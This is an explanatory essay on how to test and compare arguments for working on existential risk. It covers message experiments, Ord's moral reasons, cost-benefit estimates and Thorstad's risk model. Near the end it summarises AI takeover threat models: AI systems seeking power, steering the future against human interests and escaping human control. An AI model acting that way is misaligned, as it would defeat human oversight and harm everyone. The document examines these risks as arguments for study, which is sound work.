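# Which arguments for working on existential risk are worth testing, and how to test them

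## What does it mean to test an argument for working on existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. A small field of research and policy work tries to reduce such risks, and the organisations in it want more people to join. They can offer many reasons, including that everyone alive could die, that later generations would then never exist, and that so few people work on the problem that one more would make a large difference. The people who write the field's web pages and courses have to choose which reason to present first, and they mostly guess.

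Testing an argument means measuring its effect instead of guessing. Researchers show the argument to some people and not to others, then compare what the two groups think or do. The procedure is fairly simple, but saying exactly what the result is about takes more care.

### One reason, several texts

The definition above derives from a 2002 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises this bar as needlessly high because it excludes worldwide disasters that cause mass suffering but leave humanity alive. The broader term "global catastrophic risk" covers those as well. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, thinks the notion is not completely clear and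 asks, among other things, whether to define it by a loss of expected value or by a loss of potential. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that definitions based on lost value rest on moral assumptions that most people do not share, including longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

A text that defines existential risk as the loss of a vast and valuable future already gives readers a moral reason to care. If an experiment presents another argument after that definition, it measures the combined effect of the definition and the argument.

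Here, an argument is a set of premises that someone offers as a reason for a conclusion. The same argument can be worded in different ways. To express the premise that everyone alive could die, one leaflet might say "A sufficiently bad pandemic could kill every person now living" and another "You, your parents and all your friends could die in the same month". Either leaflet could carry the heading "existential risk reduction" or "global catastrophic risk reduction". These headings are labels, which name the cause but give no reason to support it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs surveys and experiments for charities and funders, compared labels in a 2024 pilot study. It used one description of a field that reduces threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts, and randomly assigned some respondents to see the field called "existential risk reduction" and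 others to see it called "global catastrophic risk reduction".

Suppose four leaflets make the same argument, combining two wordings (blunt and personal) with two labels ("existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk"). If the blunt "existential risk" leaflet does worse than the personal "global catastrophic risk" one, we can't tell from that pair alone whether the wording or the label made the difference. Comparing the four leaflets also can't test the argument itself, because all of them contain it. Testing the argument requires another leaflet that leaves it out.

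It is sometimes hard to tell a new wording from a new argument. Wim, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum who was planning a survey of such arguments, first wrote that everyone you know and love "would suffer and die tragically". After a commenter objected that some catastrophes might be quick and painless, Wim proposed to write that they would "die prematurely". This removes the premise that they would suffer, so strictly it yields a different argument, even though it looks like an edit for tone. Arguments are best distinguished by their premises. Defining one by its effect, for instance as "the frightening one", assumes that it frightens people, which the experiment might have tested.

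### Three things an argument might be for

A reader convinced by one of the leaflets may have concluded that an existential catastrophe would be bad, that reducing the risk deserves priority over other problems, such as malaria or factory farming, or that he or she in particular should work on it. Advocates easily move from one of these conclusions to another, but each needs premises that the others do not.

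Badness is the easiest of the three to establish. Ready Research's pitch for a project on this subject assumes that human extinction would "obviously" be bad. But badness comes in degrees. EA Global's conference talk *Psychology of existential risk* (2018) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the war with survivors, because they think of the individual deaths. He saw the bigger difference between the two wars, because only the war that kills everyone also destroys the future. A reader can therefore find extinction horrifying without thinking it far worse than other disasters.

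Deciding whether existential risk should be a priority requires comparing work on it with whatever else the same money and labour could do. The EA Forum's *Existential risk* entry records the objection that the risks, though important in principle, are at present so unlikely and so poorly understood that other work is more cost-effective. Someone who holds that view already accepts everything in both leaflets about how bad it would be if everyone died, so repeating the point with more feeling gives them no new reason to rank the work higher.

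The personal conclusion depends on the reader's skills, debts, dependants and alternatives, and on the chance that one more person would change anything. Imagine a law student who reads the leaflet about parents and friends and now rates extinction as extremely bad rather than very bad. The student still goes back to contract law, because the leaflet gave no hint of what a lawyer could do. An organisation that measured only such ratings would put the leaflet at the top of its careers page and get no applications.

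An argument that fails in this way is not always defective. A surgeon of fifty-eight may agree that the problem is the most important in the world and still be right to keep operating. Other people reach the practical conclusion without the moral premise that advocates tend to lead with. In the discussion under Nanda's *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk* (2022), one participant who was "not really a longtermist" still thought, judging by near-term effects alone, that it was far more important to get people working on AI and biological risks.

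### Force is not truth

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Its persuasive force is the change it causes in a stated outcome, among a stated audience, compared with not seeing it. A sound argument may persuade no one if it is tedious, while a false announcement that an asteroid is about to arrive would move many people. No experiment on readers can show that the premises are true, so a high score does not justify using an argument that an organisation would not otherwise defend. Rethink Priorities' researchers similarly caution, about their own work, that they do not want advocates to shape their outreach to what people like and disguise what they believe.

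The definition names an audience, an outcome and a comparison, and a claim that omits any of them has no clear meaning. The audience matters because a text about the mathematics of AI training might draw in graduate students in computer science and lose everyone else, so averaging its effect over both groups would not make sense. This is why Kim and Cappella (2019), in *An efficient message evaluation protocol*, written for health communication, tell researchers to recruit evaluators from the population the message is meant to reach. The outcome matters because one text can have a large effect on one answer and none on another, as in the example of the law student.

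Testing an argument requires a comparison, which people tend to forget. If readers rate an argument 5 out of 7 for how convincing it is, that doesn't show the argument succeeded if a text with no argument in it also scores 5. Ratings can be confusing even to the people who collect them. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) describes a casual survey of how Americans felt about various arguments for AI risk. The results were so confusing that the pollsters ended up running four versions. Rethink Priorities included a made-up, vaguely pleasant phrase, "positive action", as something like a baseline for its own ratings. A commenter suggested adding something everyone would agree was mediocre, such as "Effective Lawnmowing", to show how bad the low scores were.

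### What the experiment does

Polling an audience before and after a debate can give a misleading measure of persuasion. A forum post about one public debate reported that fewer of the audience seemed convinced by the end, but Wim, who had been there, replied that the voting page had not been loading. Probably far fewer people voted the second time, and those who did may have differed from the rest. Even with a working page, the sample would have been limited to people who chose to attend, and some people change their answer simply because they are asked twice.

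Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who reads what. The researcher recruits one pool of people and randomly assigns some to read the argument and the others to read a control message, a text of similar length that gives no reason to care about existential risk. Any differences between the groups beforehand, whether in age, politics or something nobody thought to ask about, are then due to chance. Because both groups read something, the comparison also accounts for the effects of simply reading a text for a study.

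The choice of control message affects what the test measures. If the control is about the history of bicycles, the argument text differs from it in two ways, because it mentions human extinction and also gives a reason to care about it. A control that describes existential risk neutrally, without giving a reason to care, comes closer to isolating the effect of the argument.

In an invented example, 2,000 students are randomly assigned to read either the leaflet about parents and friends or a neutral description, with 1,000 in each group. All of them then answer the same three questions.

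| Answer given | Control message | Argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction would be extremely bad | 880 (88%) | 930 (93%) | +5 points |
| It belongs among the world's top three priorities | 200 (20%) | 260 (26%) | +6 points |
| I am likely to apply for a job or course in the field within a year | 30 (3%) | 30 (3%) | 0 points |

The last column estimates the average treatment effect. For each question, let Y(1) be the answer a student would give after reading the argument and Y(0) the answer the same student would give after reading the control message, with yes scored 1 and no scored 0. The effect on that student is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each student reads only one text. The average treatment effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all the students, and with random assignment the difference between the two group averages is an unbiased estimate of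 it. For the question about priorities, the estimate is 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. Without the control group, someone might have concluded that the leaflet convinced 26 per cent of its readers, when 20 per cent would have given the same answer anyway.

Chance differences between the groups can still affect the results. With groups of this size, the usual 95 per cent margin of error on the priorities question is about 3.7 points, so the gain there is probably real, though it could be as small as 2 points or nearly as large as 10. On the question about applying, the margin is about 1.5 points either way. The zero in that row is therefore consistent with an argument that has no effect, but also with one that raises applications from 30 per thousand to 45, which would be a very good result for a recruiter. The same problem arises with other rare outcomes, including decisions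 to change careers.

An average can also hide changes of mind that cancel out. The 6 points might come from 60 students in every thousand changing their minds in favour and none against, or equally from 160 changing in favour and 100 against. The experiment as described cannot distinguish the two cases, and the difference would matter to an organisation that expects to meet the same students again next year.

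### Two proposals

The idea of running such tests on existential risk came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and apply the best ways of helping others. Members of its online forum had been arguing for years about how to present the subject. Nanda's post appeared in February 2022, and two months later Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, discussed which of two of the main labels to use. There was some data on related questions. The EA Forum's *Effective altruism messaging* index lists a 2020 study of the most convincing argument for effective donations and a 2022 survey of what Germans thought of translations of "longtermism".

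Wim, apparently Wim Howson Creutzberg, told the forum's members about a big survey that would show which of the many reasons for concern "get people hooked", and asked them to spend three minutes on a form saying which arguments should have priority. Ready Research credits a similar project to Creutzberg, Michael Aird and David Moss, and attaches a "Post-CHERI Project Plan". CHERI was the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, a research fellowship programme now called Pivotal Research, according to the EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* page. Papers by its fellows began to appear in August 2021 and the new name was in use by April 2024, so the plan most likely dates from between the two. The survey's results do not seem to have been published, and it is unclear whether anyone ran it.

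David Moss connects this plan to the other proposal because he manages the survey team at Rethink Priorities, which asked for money around the end of 2023 on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects in public. *Testing responses to "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk" etc* criticised the debate about framing for relying largely on "a priori speculation" and proposed experiments instead. One donor found it "hard to believe nobody has done this yet". Moss attributed this to a coordination problem: a broad study is somewhat useful to many organisations but decisive for none, so none pays for it, whereas it is easy to find a sponsor for a test of one group's own advertisement. More than 80 per cent of the team's projects were private commissions, and most of their results are never made public.

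The team acknowledged that all the framings might perform alike, but would count this as only a qualified failure because people could then stop arguing about them. It also acknowledged that decision-makers might ignore the findings or rely on them more than the evidence justified. The donor who had welcomed the project shared the worry about overreliance. Several individual donors contributed, and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, covered the rest of the funding gap. The team published three pilot studies in November 2024, in which "longtermism" was the least liked of the ideas tested. By late 2025 it had published two further studies and was planning more, probably on how AI framings compare with general effective altruism ones.

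These pilots tested names and short descriptions. Rethink Priorities points out that a poor result for longtermism under those conditions doesn't mean every longtermist argument would do badly, and that its earlier message tests found significant variation between messages. Wim's survey, by contrast, was meant to compare the reasons themselves.

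## Which moral reasons for preventing existential catastrophe could be compared?

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, gives five kinds of moral reason for preventing an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would kill people now alive and stop later generations from existing. Letting it happen would betray earlier generations and would be imprudent of humanity as a whole. The catastrophe might also remove the only intelligent life in the universe.

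In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*, Ord explained why he offers so many moral reasons for preventing existential catastrophe. Earlier discussion had relied on one technical argument, that even a tiny chance of extinction matters enormously because the future could hold roughly 10^30 people. Ord always found this "a bit like a trick", similar to a proof that zero equals one in which nobody can find the faulty step. He noticed that people from the humanities found it alarming that anyone would make moral decisions that way. He wanted a reader who accepts any one of his reasons to be able to ignore the rest.

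That only works if the reasons are independent, and some of them rely on premises from others. All five also depend on the factual claims that the danger is real and that somebody can reduce it.

### Deaths among people now alive

Ord calls the reasons rooted in the present the most obvious. Almost any realistic existential catastrophe would kill billions of people or wreck their lives, those deaths would be terrible, and the catastrophe could come soon enough to kill people who are alive today. Anyone who accepts these premises has a reason to prevent it, whatever they think about the distant future. Ord admits one exception, which is that everyone might painlessly disappear at the end of a natural life, leaving no successors. That would destroy humanity's future without harming anyone living, but people in the field don't expect that kind of catastrophe.

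The version about the reader's own family relies on the reader's special attachment to a few people, whereas the general version relies on concern for strangers. The family version doesn't get stronger as the death toll rises, since it would apply equally to a disaster that killed only the reader's household. A leaflet about the reader's parents and friends therefore makes a different moral argument from a leaflet about eight billion people, although both are about the deaths of people now alive.

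The problem with both versions is that they give extinction no special status. If only deaths matter, a plague that kills 80 per cent of humanity is four-fifths as bad as one that kills everybody, and preventing either has to compete with malaria nets and safer roads on cost per life saved. Defenders reply that work on extinction risk can save lives more cheaply because so many are at stake at once. Whether it does depends on cost calculations, which the dispute over longtermism has made fairly explicit.

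### People who would never live

The reason that moves Ord most is the loss of the future. Parfit gave the classic statement of it by comparing peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With a population of 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would kill another 80 million. The difference in deaths between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. Parfit still thought the difference between the two wars mattered more, because the 80 million survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Bostrom estimated humanity's potential at 10^16 lives of normal length, which he considers conservative and which is more than a million times the number of people alive now.

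Parfit's conclusion depends on several premises: humanity would probably have a long future if it survived, the lives in that future would be good on the whole, it is bad if good lives never take place, and extinction is irreversible. The last premise is the easiest to accept.

Ord defends the importance of future people by arguing that lives do not count for less merely because they come later. Hardly anyone believes that an older brother matters more than a younger one with an equally long and happy life, or that a death 10,000 years from now matters more than 20,000 times as much as a death 11,000 years from now. Yet both would follow if lives lost 1 per cent of their importance with each year of delay.

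But this argument concerns people who will exist at some point. The strongest objection is that it doesn't show that anything has gone wrong if they never exist at all. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found Ord's case for the long-term future incomplete, and recalled that the younger Ord sometimes took comfort in the thought that outright destruction might not be bad, since merely possible people can't suffer from never being born. The usual reply is that most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony, even though a child who is never conceived doesn't exist to benefit. It would be odd if possible misery counted against creating someone but possible happiness didn't count in favor. Some philosophers accept this asymmetry, though, and the question remains open.

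The premise that future lives would be good also deserves attention, because people differ in how strongly they believe it. Ord supports it with the record of the past two centuries, in which life expectancy more than doubled and literacy went from rare to normal. He says he would be less concerned about existential risk if the trends pointed to a dreary future.

### What people say about Parfit's comparison

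Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him, and *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more believable, and replaced "peace" and "nuclear war" with more neutral words. Participants who put no catastrophe first and total death last then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dead. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

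The main study randomly divided 1,251 British participants among five versions of the question. One was the plain version just described. Another replaced people with zebras. In a third, the catastrophe left 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children but killed no one. A fourth reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover and have a long future if anyone survived. In the last, if humanity survived, it had a very long future that was "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the plain and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

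| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 of 213 (23%) | 27 of 144 (19%) | 24 of 65 (37%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| Zebras | 98 of 221 (44%) | 55 of 159 (35%) | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 97 of 208 (47%) | 44 of 153 (29%) | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 97 of 193 (50%) | 58 of 147 (39%) | – | – |
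| Utopian future | 165 of 215 (77%) | 105 of 157 (67%) | 63 of 82 (77%) | 35 of 37 (95%) |

Each cell gives the number who found extinction uniquely bad, out of those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order. Parfit's guess was right for the British, the Americans and the students. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people focus on the victims, so their judgement shifts when the victims are zebras or when nobody dies, and that they neglect the long term until someone mentions it. The evidence about victims is a little weaker, because the difference between the sterility and plain versions among Americans was not statistically significant (p = 0.059).

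Only people who gave the expected ranking were asked the question about differences, so the groups in the table are no longer exactly the randomly assigned ones. In the British sample, this excluded 17 per cent of the plain group and 22 per cent of the group with the reminder. If everyone excluded is counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the share who do find it uniquely bad is 19 per cent for the plain version, 39 per cent for the reminder and 67 per cent for the utopia, so the pattern remains.

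It is harder to say which part of the utopian version changed people's answers. Besides an excellent future, it described a certain recovery from the 80 per cent catastrophe, which the plain version left open. Its description of extinction also included the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, which is a different reason for regretting extinction, closer to Ord's reason about the past. So the quality of future lives may not explain the whole 27-point gap between the reminder and the utopia among British participants. To separate the two reasons, an experimenter would have to describe the excellent future in one text and the loss of knowledge and culture in another.

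Most of the committed respondents who got the plain version found extinction uniquely bad, and the researchers suggest that this judgement may be a key reason people devote themselves to preventing it. But they recruited this group through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where arguments like Parfit's circulate, so respondents may just as well have picked up the judgement after getting involved.

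An earlier part of the project asked 183 Americans about extinction on its own, and about 78 per cent called it bad. They rated the importance of funding work to prevent extinction, relative to areas such as education, health care and social security, at an average of 5.43 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. Different people judged Parfit's comparison, but if these respondents resembled the Americans who did, most of them would not have found extinction uniquely bad. People may therefore be able to rank the cause highly without sharing Parfit's view. The rating doesn't show how much money they would give to the cause, however, because the question named no sums and no programme, and it came in a survey about human extinction.

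### Debts to the past, prudence and rarity

Ord's other three reasons can appeal to someone who doubts that merely possible people count. One is that we owe something for the tools, knowledge and institutions that some 10,000 generations have handed down. Without these, Ord says, even a crude iron shovel would be forever beyond our reach. Since we can't give anything back to the dead, we owe it to later generations instead. Ord takes the idea of a partnership between generations from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *The Precipice Quotes*, Ord lists three ways to fail one's ancestors: abandoning their hopes, betraying their trust, and neglecting the duty to pass their work on.

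One difficulty with a duty to past generations is that the dead can't gain or lose from anything that happens now. Most of them also never intended a gift to humanity, and worked for their children, their village or their god. But people already accept duties to the dead. They carry out wills and keep promises to dying parents, and few think the duty lapses because the other person will never find out. This reply seems weaker for a debt to 10,000 generations of strangers than for a promise to one's mother. Still, the duty has an advantage for a sceptical audience because it doesn't depend on how many people the future would contain.

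In the argument from prudence, Ord treats humanity as a single agent, much as people speak of a country's interests. A typical species lasts about a million years and humanity is about 200,000 years old, so he compares humanity to an adolescent a fifth of the way through life, with new strength and little judgement. On this scale, looking two election cycles ahead is like planning the next eight hours. A person who risked the rest of their life for one afternoon would be reckless, and Ord thinks humanity is reckless in the same sense.

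Humanity may not be enough of an agent to have a character. Ord himself says that if one country holds back from a dangerous technology, others may run ahead. In that case, every country could act prudently by its own standards and the result could still be terrible. The deeper objection is that imprudence means neglecting one's own interests, so calling humanity imprudent assumes that it has an interest in its future. That seems to bring back the argument about future generations. Defenders can avoid relying on that argument by pointing to living people. If governments spend less on preventing catastrophes than their own citizens' safety warrants, they are being imprudent whatever one thinks about future generations.

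Finally, Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life, or with any life at all. Ord attributes versions of this idea to the physicist Max Tegmark and the astronomers Martin Rees and Carl Sagan. If Earth is the only such place, and if losing the only thing of its kind is worse than losing one of many, then human extinction would matter on a cosmic scale.

Nobody knows whether the factual premise is true, though a fair chance that it is may be enough. The moral premise is weaker, since rarity alone doesn't make a thing valuable; the end of a unique disease would be no loss. A better argument available to Ord is that only humans or their successors could decide to save other species, which will otherwise die out in about a billion years, when the Earth becomes too hot. This makes humanity important even to someone who cares more about whales than about people. The zebra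 version of Parfit's comparison gives some evidence that people are troubled by the end of a species, at least an animal one, although Schubert and colleagues attribute the result to people focusing less on the victims.

### Does anyone have to care about future people?

Advocates who agree on the policy still disagree about whether to mention future generations. Scott Alexander's post *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* argues for leaving them out when talking to non-philosophers. He cites researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate that transformative AI, which would drastically change the world, had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. If unaligned AI might kill people under fifty and everyone they know, he thinks it is inefficient to start by asking them to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. He also argues that talking about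 existential risk focuses objections on the most important question, whether there is a high chance that we will all die soon.

Alexander thinks the two outlooks rarely lead to different actions. To produce a disagreement, he invents a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million deaths averted, so someone who counts only the present is indifferent, while a longtermist strongly prefers the chance to prevent the war. He says such choices almost never come up.

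In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) support part of this position with a calculation for the United States. They propose spending less than $400 billion over a decade on measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, such as vaccine prototypes, arms control and safety research. They assume that these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over that decade.

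- An average American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Over 330 million people that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- The US Department of Transportation values a life saved through small reductions in risk at $7 million or more, judging by what people will pay for safety. That makes the benefit about $1.27 trillion.
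- Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

The benefit exceeds the cost even if foreigners and the unborn are given no weight. The 0.1-point figure is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the programme would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate.

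They also think that the best-known argument from future generations would require too much sacrifice to guide a democracy. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. A longtermist can reject this conclusion by holding that people matter equally whenever they live, but that there are limits to what a state can force its citizens to give up. Similarly, people who think foreigners matter equally rarely demand unlimited foreign aid.

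*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, posted on the same forum four months after Alexander's post, argues the opposing view. The difficulty it raises concerns how reducing the risk compares with other ways of doing good. Shulman and Thornley ask whether governments should spend more than they do now, but a donor or a student asks whether reducing the risk is the best thing to do, and the same figures support that much less well. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of at least five billion deaths saves at least five million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. In Alexander's post, $30 million given to proven health charities saves 7,000 lives, or about $4,300 each. Even with the more optimistic cut of 0.5 points, the programme costs $16,000 a life, nearly four times as much as the charities.

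These are averages over a large government programme, the best parts of which would do better, and they leave out its effect on smaller disasters. Alexander expects that $30 million could buy much more than a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of apocalypse, whereas at Shulman and Thornley's cautious rate that reduction costs $400 million. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the cost of a very small change in probability, which nobody can measure well. People who value future generations could be wrong about that cost by a large factor and still have good reason to choose this cause, but people who count only the living could not, and might reasonably choose malaria nets. The advice to leave out future people is therefore safest when the aim is to get a government to spend more, and riskier when it is to persuade someone to choose this cause over every other.

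In a comment on Alexander's post, William MacAskill, a philosopher whose book *What We Owe the Future* argues for longtermism, warned against promoting a means instead of the goal. People who give up meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which does nothing for animals. Similarly, someone who fears AI only for the present generation's sake might decide that the prospect of digital immortality outweighs a small risk of disaster, and try to speed AI up. Or AI progress might slow down, and the recruits would leave. Another commenter replied that anyone who is to work on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI anyway, so putting longtermism first only adds a step. Both could be right, since the commenter is talking about recruiting people and MacAskill about keeping them.

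### How high risk can lower the value of reducing it

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) shows that a frightening probability and a vast future can work against each other, though leaflets often combine them as if each strengthened the other. The paper starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent and nearly a thousand at 0.1 per cent.

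Now suppose someone can reduce the risk in this century only. Surviving the century is worth v/r, which includes the value of the century itself and the expected value of the centuries after it.

| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Value of surviving this century | 5v | 50v |
| Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Value of cutting it by one percentage point | 0.05v | 0.5v |

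Cutting risk by a tenth removes ten times as much risk when the risk is 20 per cent as when it is 2 per cent, but the future it protects is worth only a tenth as much, so the two effects cancel. If risk falls by one percentage point in both cases, the more dangerous world gains only a tenth as much, because humanity there will probably die out in the next few centuries even if it survives this one.

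Even if the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only half a century when the risk is 20 per cent per century. A much higher value depends on the danger passing, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is 20 per cent for two centuries and 0.1 per cent ever after, the same cut is worth 16 centuries. With ten dangerous centuries it is worth 2.8, and with fifty it is worth 0.1. A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has that chance every day this year. It makes sense for the first to spend almost anything on safety, and for the second to enjoy the time that is left.

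Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. If new technology has made this century dangerous, later technology could make later centuries worse. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as unity and patience. But if all countries united, a government that now serves 5 per cent of the world's people would have at most twenty times as many to care about, and Thorstad thinks that increase is far too small to end the danger. He takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety, but he objects that it treats consumption as the source of risk, when the most feared dangers come from technology. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI itself could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage the risks. This omission matters because many people who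 worry about AI expect something of the kind.

The argument applies mainly to the loss of future generations. It doesn't weaken the case for preventing the deaths of living people, where a higher risk makes the work more valuable. In a population of 8 billion, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth saves 160 million people in expectation, while cutting a 2 per cent risk by a tenth saves 16 million. The cosmic reason is weaker if what matters is how long intelligence lasts, since another catastrophe would soon follow. If the debt to the past is a duty to keep the chain of generations going for as long as possible, it weakens in the same way, but a duty not to be the generation that breaks the chain is unaffected. The charge of imprudence is also unaffected, as long as it rests on the interests of the living.

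A leaflet that cites a high risk to argue for protecting a vast future therefore also needs the premise that the danger is temporary. Ord's image of a narrow ledge with safe country beyond it implies this premise.

### Who should respond to which reason

If a reason persuades people through its moral premise, it should work best on those who already accept that premise. There is some evidence of this for the loss of future generations. In Schubert and colleagues' survey of 183 Americans, people who expected a better future thought extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). So did people who thought that a new happy person makes the world better, though the correlation was weaker (0.22). In the larger British and American samples, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. These correlations don't show that reading an argument changed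 anyone's mind. The other predictions below are guesses that an experiment could refute.

| Reason | Premise an audience must accept | Prediction about who will respond |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive | A catastrophe could come within decades, and the deaths of strangers matter | People who already give to disaster relief or global health, if they believe the risk is high |
| Deaths of the reader's family and friends | A catastrophe could come within their lifetimes | Parents of young children, including those with little interest in humanity at large |
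| Loss of future generations | The future would be good, and it is bad if good lives never begin | Optimists about the future, and people who score well on tests of reflection |
| Debt to past generations | An inheritance creates a duty to pass it on | People attached to a religion, a tradition or a craft, including many who dislike arguments from large numbers |
| Humanity's imprudence | Humanity can act recklessly, as a country can | People who favour international institutions, and those who manage risks for a living |
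| Loss of the only intelligent life | Earth may be alone, and this makes its loss worse | Astronomers, biologists and conservationists |

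## Which reasons say that the risk is real and that one person's work would help?

A moral reason for preventing a catastrophe supports choosing a career only if the reader also believes that the catastrophe has a real chance of happening, that people can lower this chance, and that one more person would help them lower it further. Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the next. For example, it would be terrible if a nearby star exploded and sterilised the Earth, but hardly anyone should choose a career because of it, since such an explosion is extremely unlikely and nobody could stop it.

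### Is a 1 per cent chance enough?

In a 2022 forum post, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime at 1 per cent or more, and the chance that an engineered pandemic does so at 0.1 per cent or more. He argued that either claim is enough to justify working on the problem.

Nanda's minimum figures are a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone and a 0.1 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic does. In a population of 8 billion, that amounts to 80 million expected deaths from AI and 8 million from pandemics. Spread over fifty years, this is 1.6 million a year from AI and 160,000 a year from pandemics. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, which is fewer than the AI figure but more than the pandemic one. Some people refuse to compare these numbers, because malaria kills people every year, whereas the AI figure is an average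 over a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 1 per cent chance that everybody does. Nanda replied that nobody needs a formal theory of expected value to want bridges and aeroplanes that fail far less often than one time in a thousand.

His case for the 1 per cent starts from the human brain. Evolution produced general intelligence by a slow and wasteful process, so engineers can probably produce it too, and nothing suggests that human ability is the upper limit. People find it hard to specify the right objective for an AI system, and AI systems achieve objectives in unexpected ways. A system that can plan, and that understands how power is useful, may have an incentive to acquire it. For pandemics, he asked readers to imagine COVID-19 with the 30 per cent death rate of smallpox, and pointed to laboratories that try to make dangerous viruses spread more easily.

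Neither argument gives a probability. The second also leaves a particularly large gap between a pandemic much worse than COVID-19 and one that kills everybody, including submarine crews and remote farmers. Nanda conceded this, said that biology was not his field, and added that the collapse of civilisation would be bad enough for him. That concern is reasonable, but it means the reader has to accept a probability of collapse rather than of extinction.

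The figures are also deliberately low. Arguing for 1 per cent leaves the reader less to dispute than arguing for Nanda's own estimate for AI, which was 10 to 20 per cent in 2022. He now works at Google DeepMind, and a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives his current figure as at least 10 per cent, which he considers absurdly high.

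### Ten arguments about AI

Nanda gave one argument for the conclusion about AI. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024), by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, lists ten arguments. The table sorts these ten by what would go wrong.

| What would go wrong | Argument | In short |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes control, or people hand it over | Competent non-aligned agents | Capable systems pursue goals that are bad for people |
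| | Second species | Humans dominate other animals by being more able, and AI would dominate humans in the same way |
| | Loss of control via inferiority | AI decides better than people do, so people leave most decisions to it |
| | Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices |
| People do the damage with AI's help | Human non-alignment | Some people gain enough power to build a future that most others would find catastrophic |
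| | Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies |
| | Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that leaves every competitor worse off |
| Something unforeseen happens | Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how the systems work |
| | Large impacts | Very large changes tend to bring large risks |
| No mechanism given | Expert opinion | The people best placed to judge think the risk substantial |

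AI Impacts cautions that several of the ten arguments describe the same events using different concepts, so a reader who gives each argument a 2 per cent chance of being right can't add those chances up to 20 per cent.

The argument from **competent non-aligned agents** is the closest to Nanda's:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. People won't work out how to give those systems goals compatible with human welfare and values.
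3. The systems will be highly competent, and will therefore gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. So AI systems will largely control the future, and steer it against human interests.

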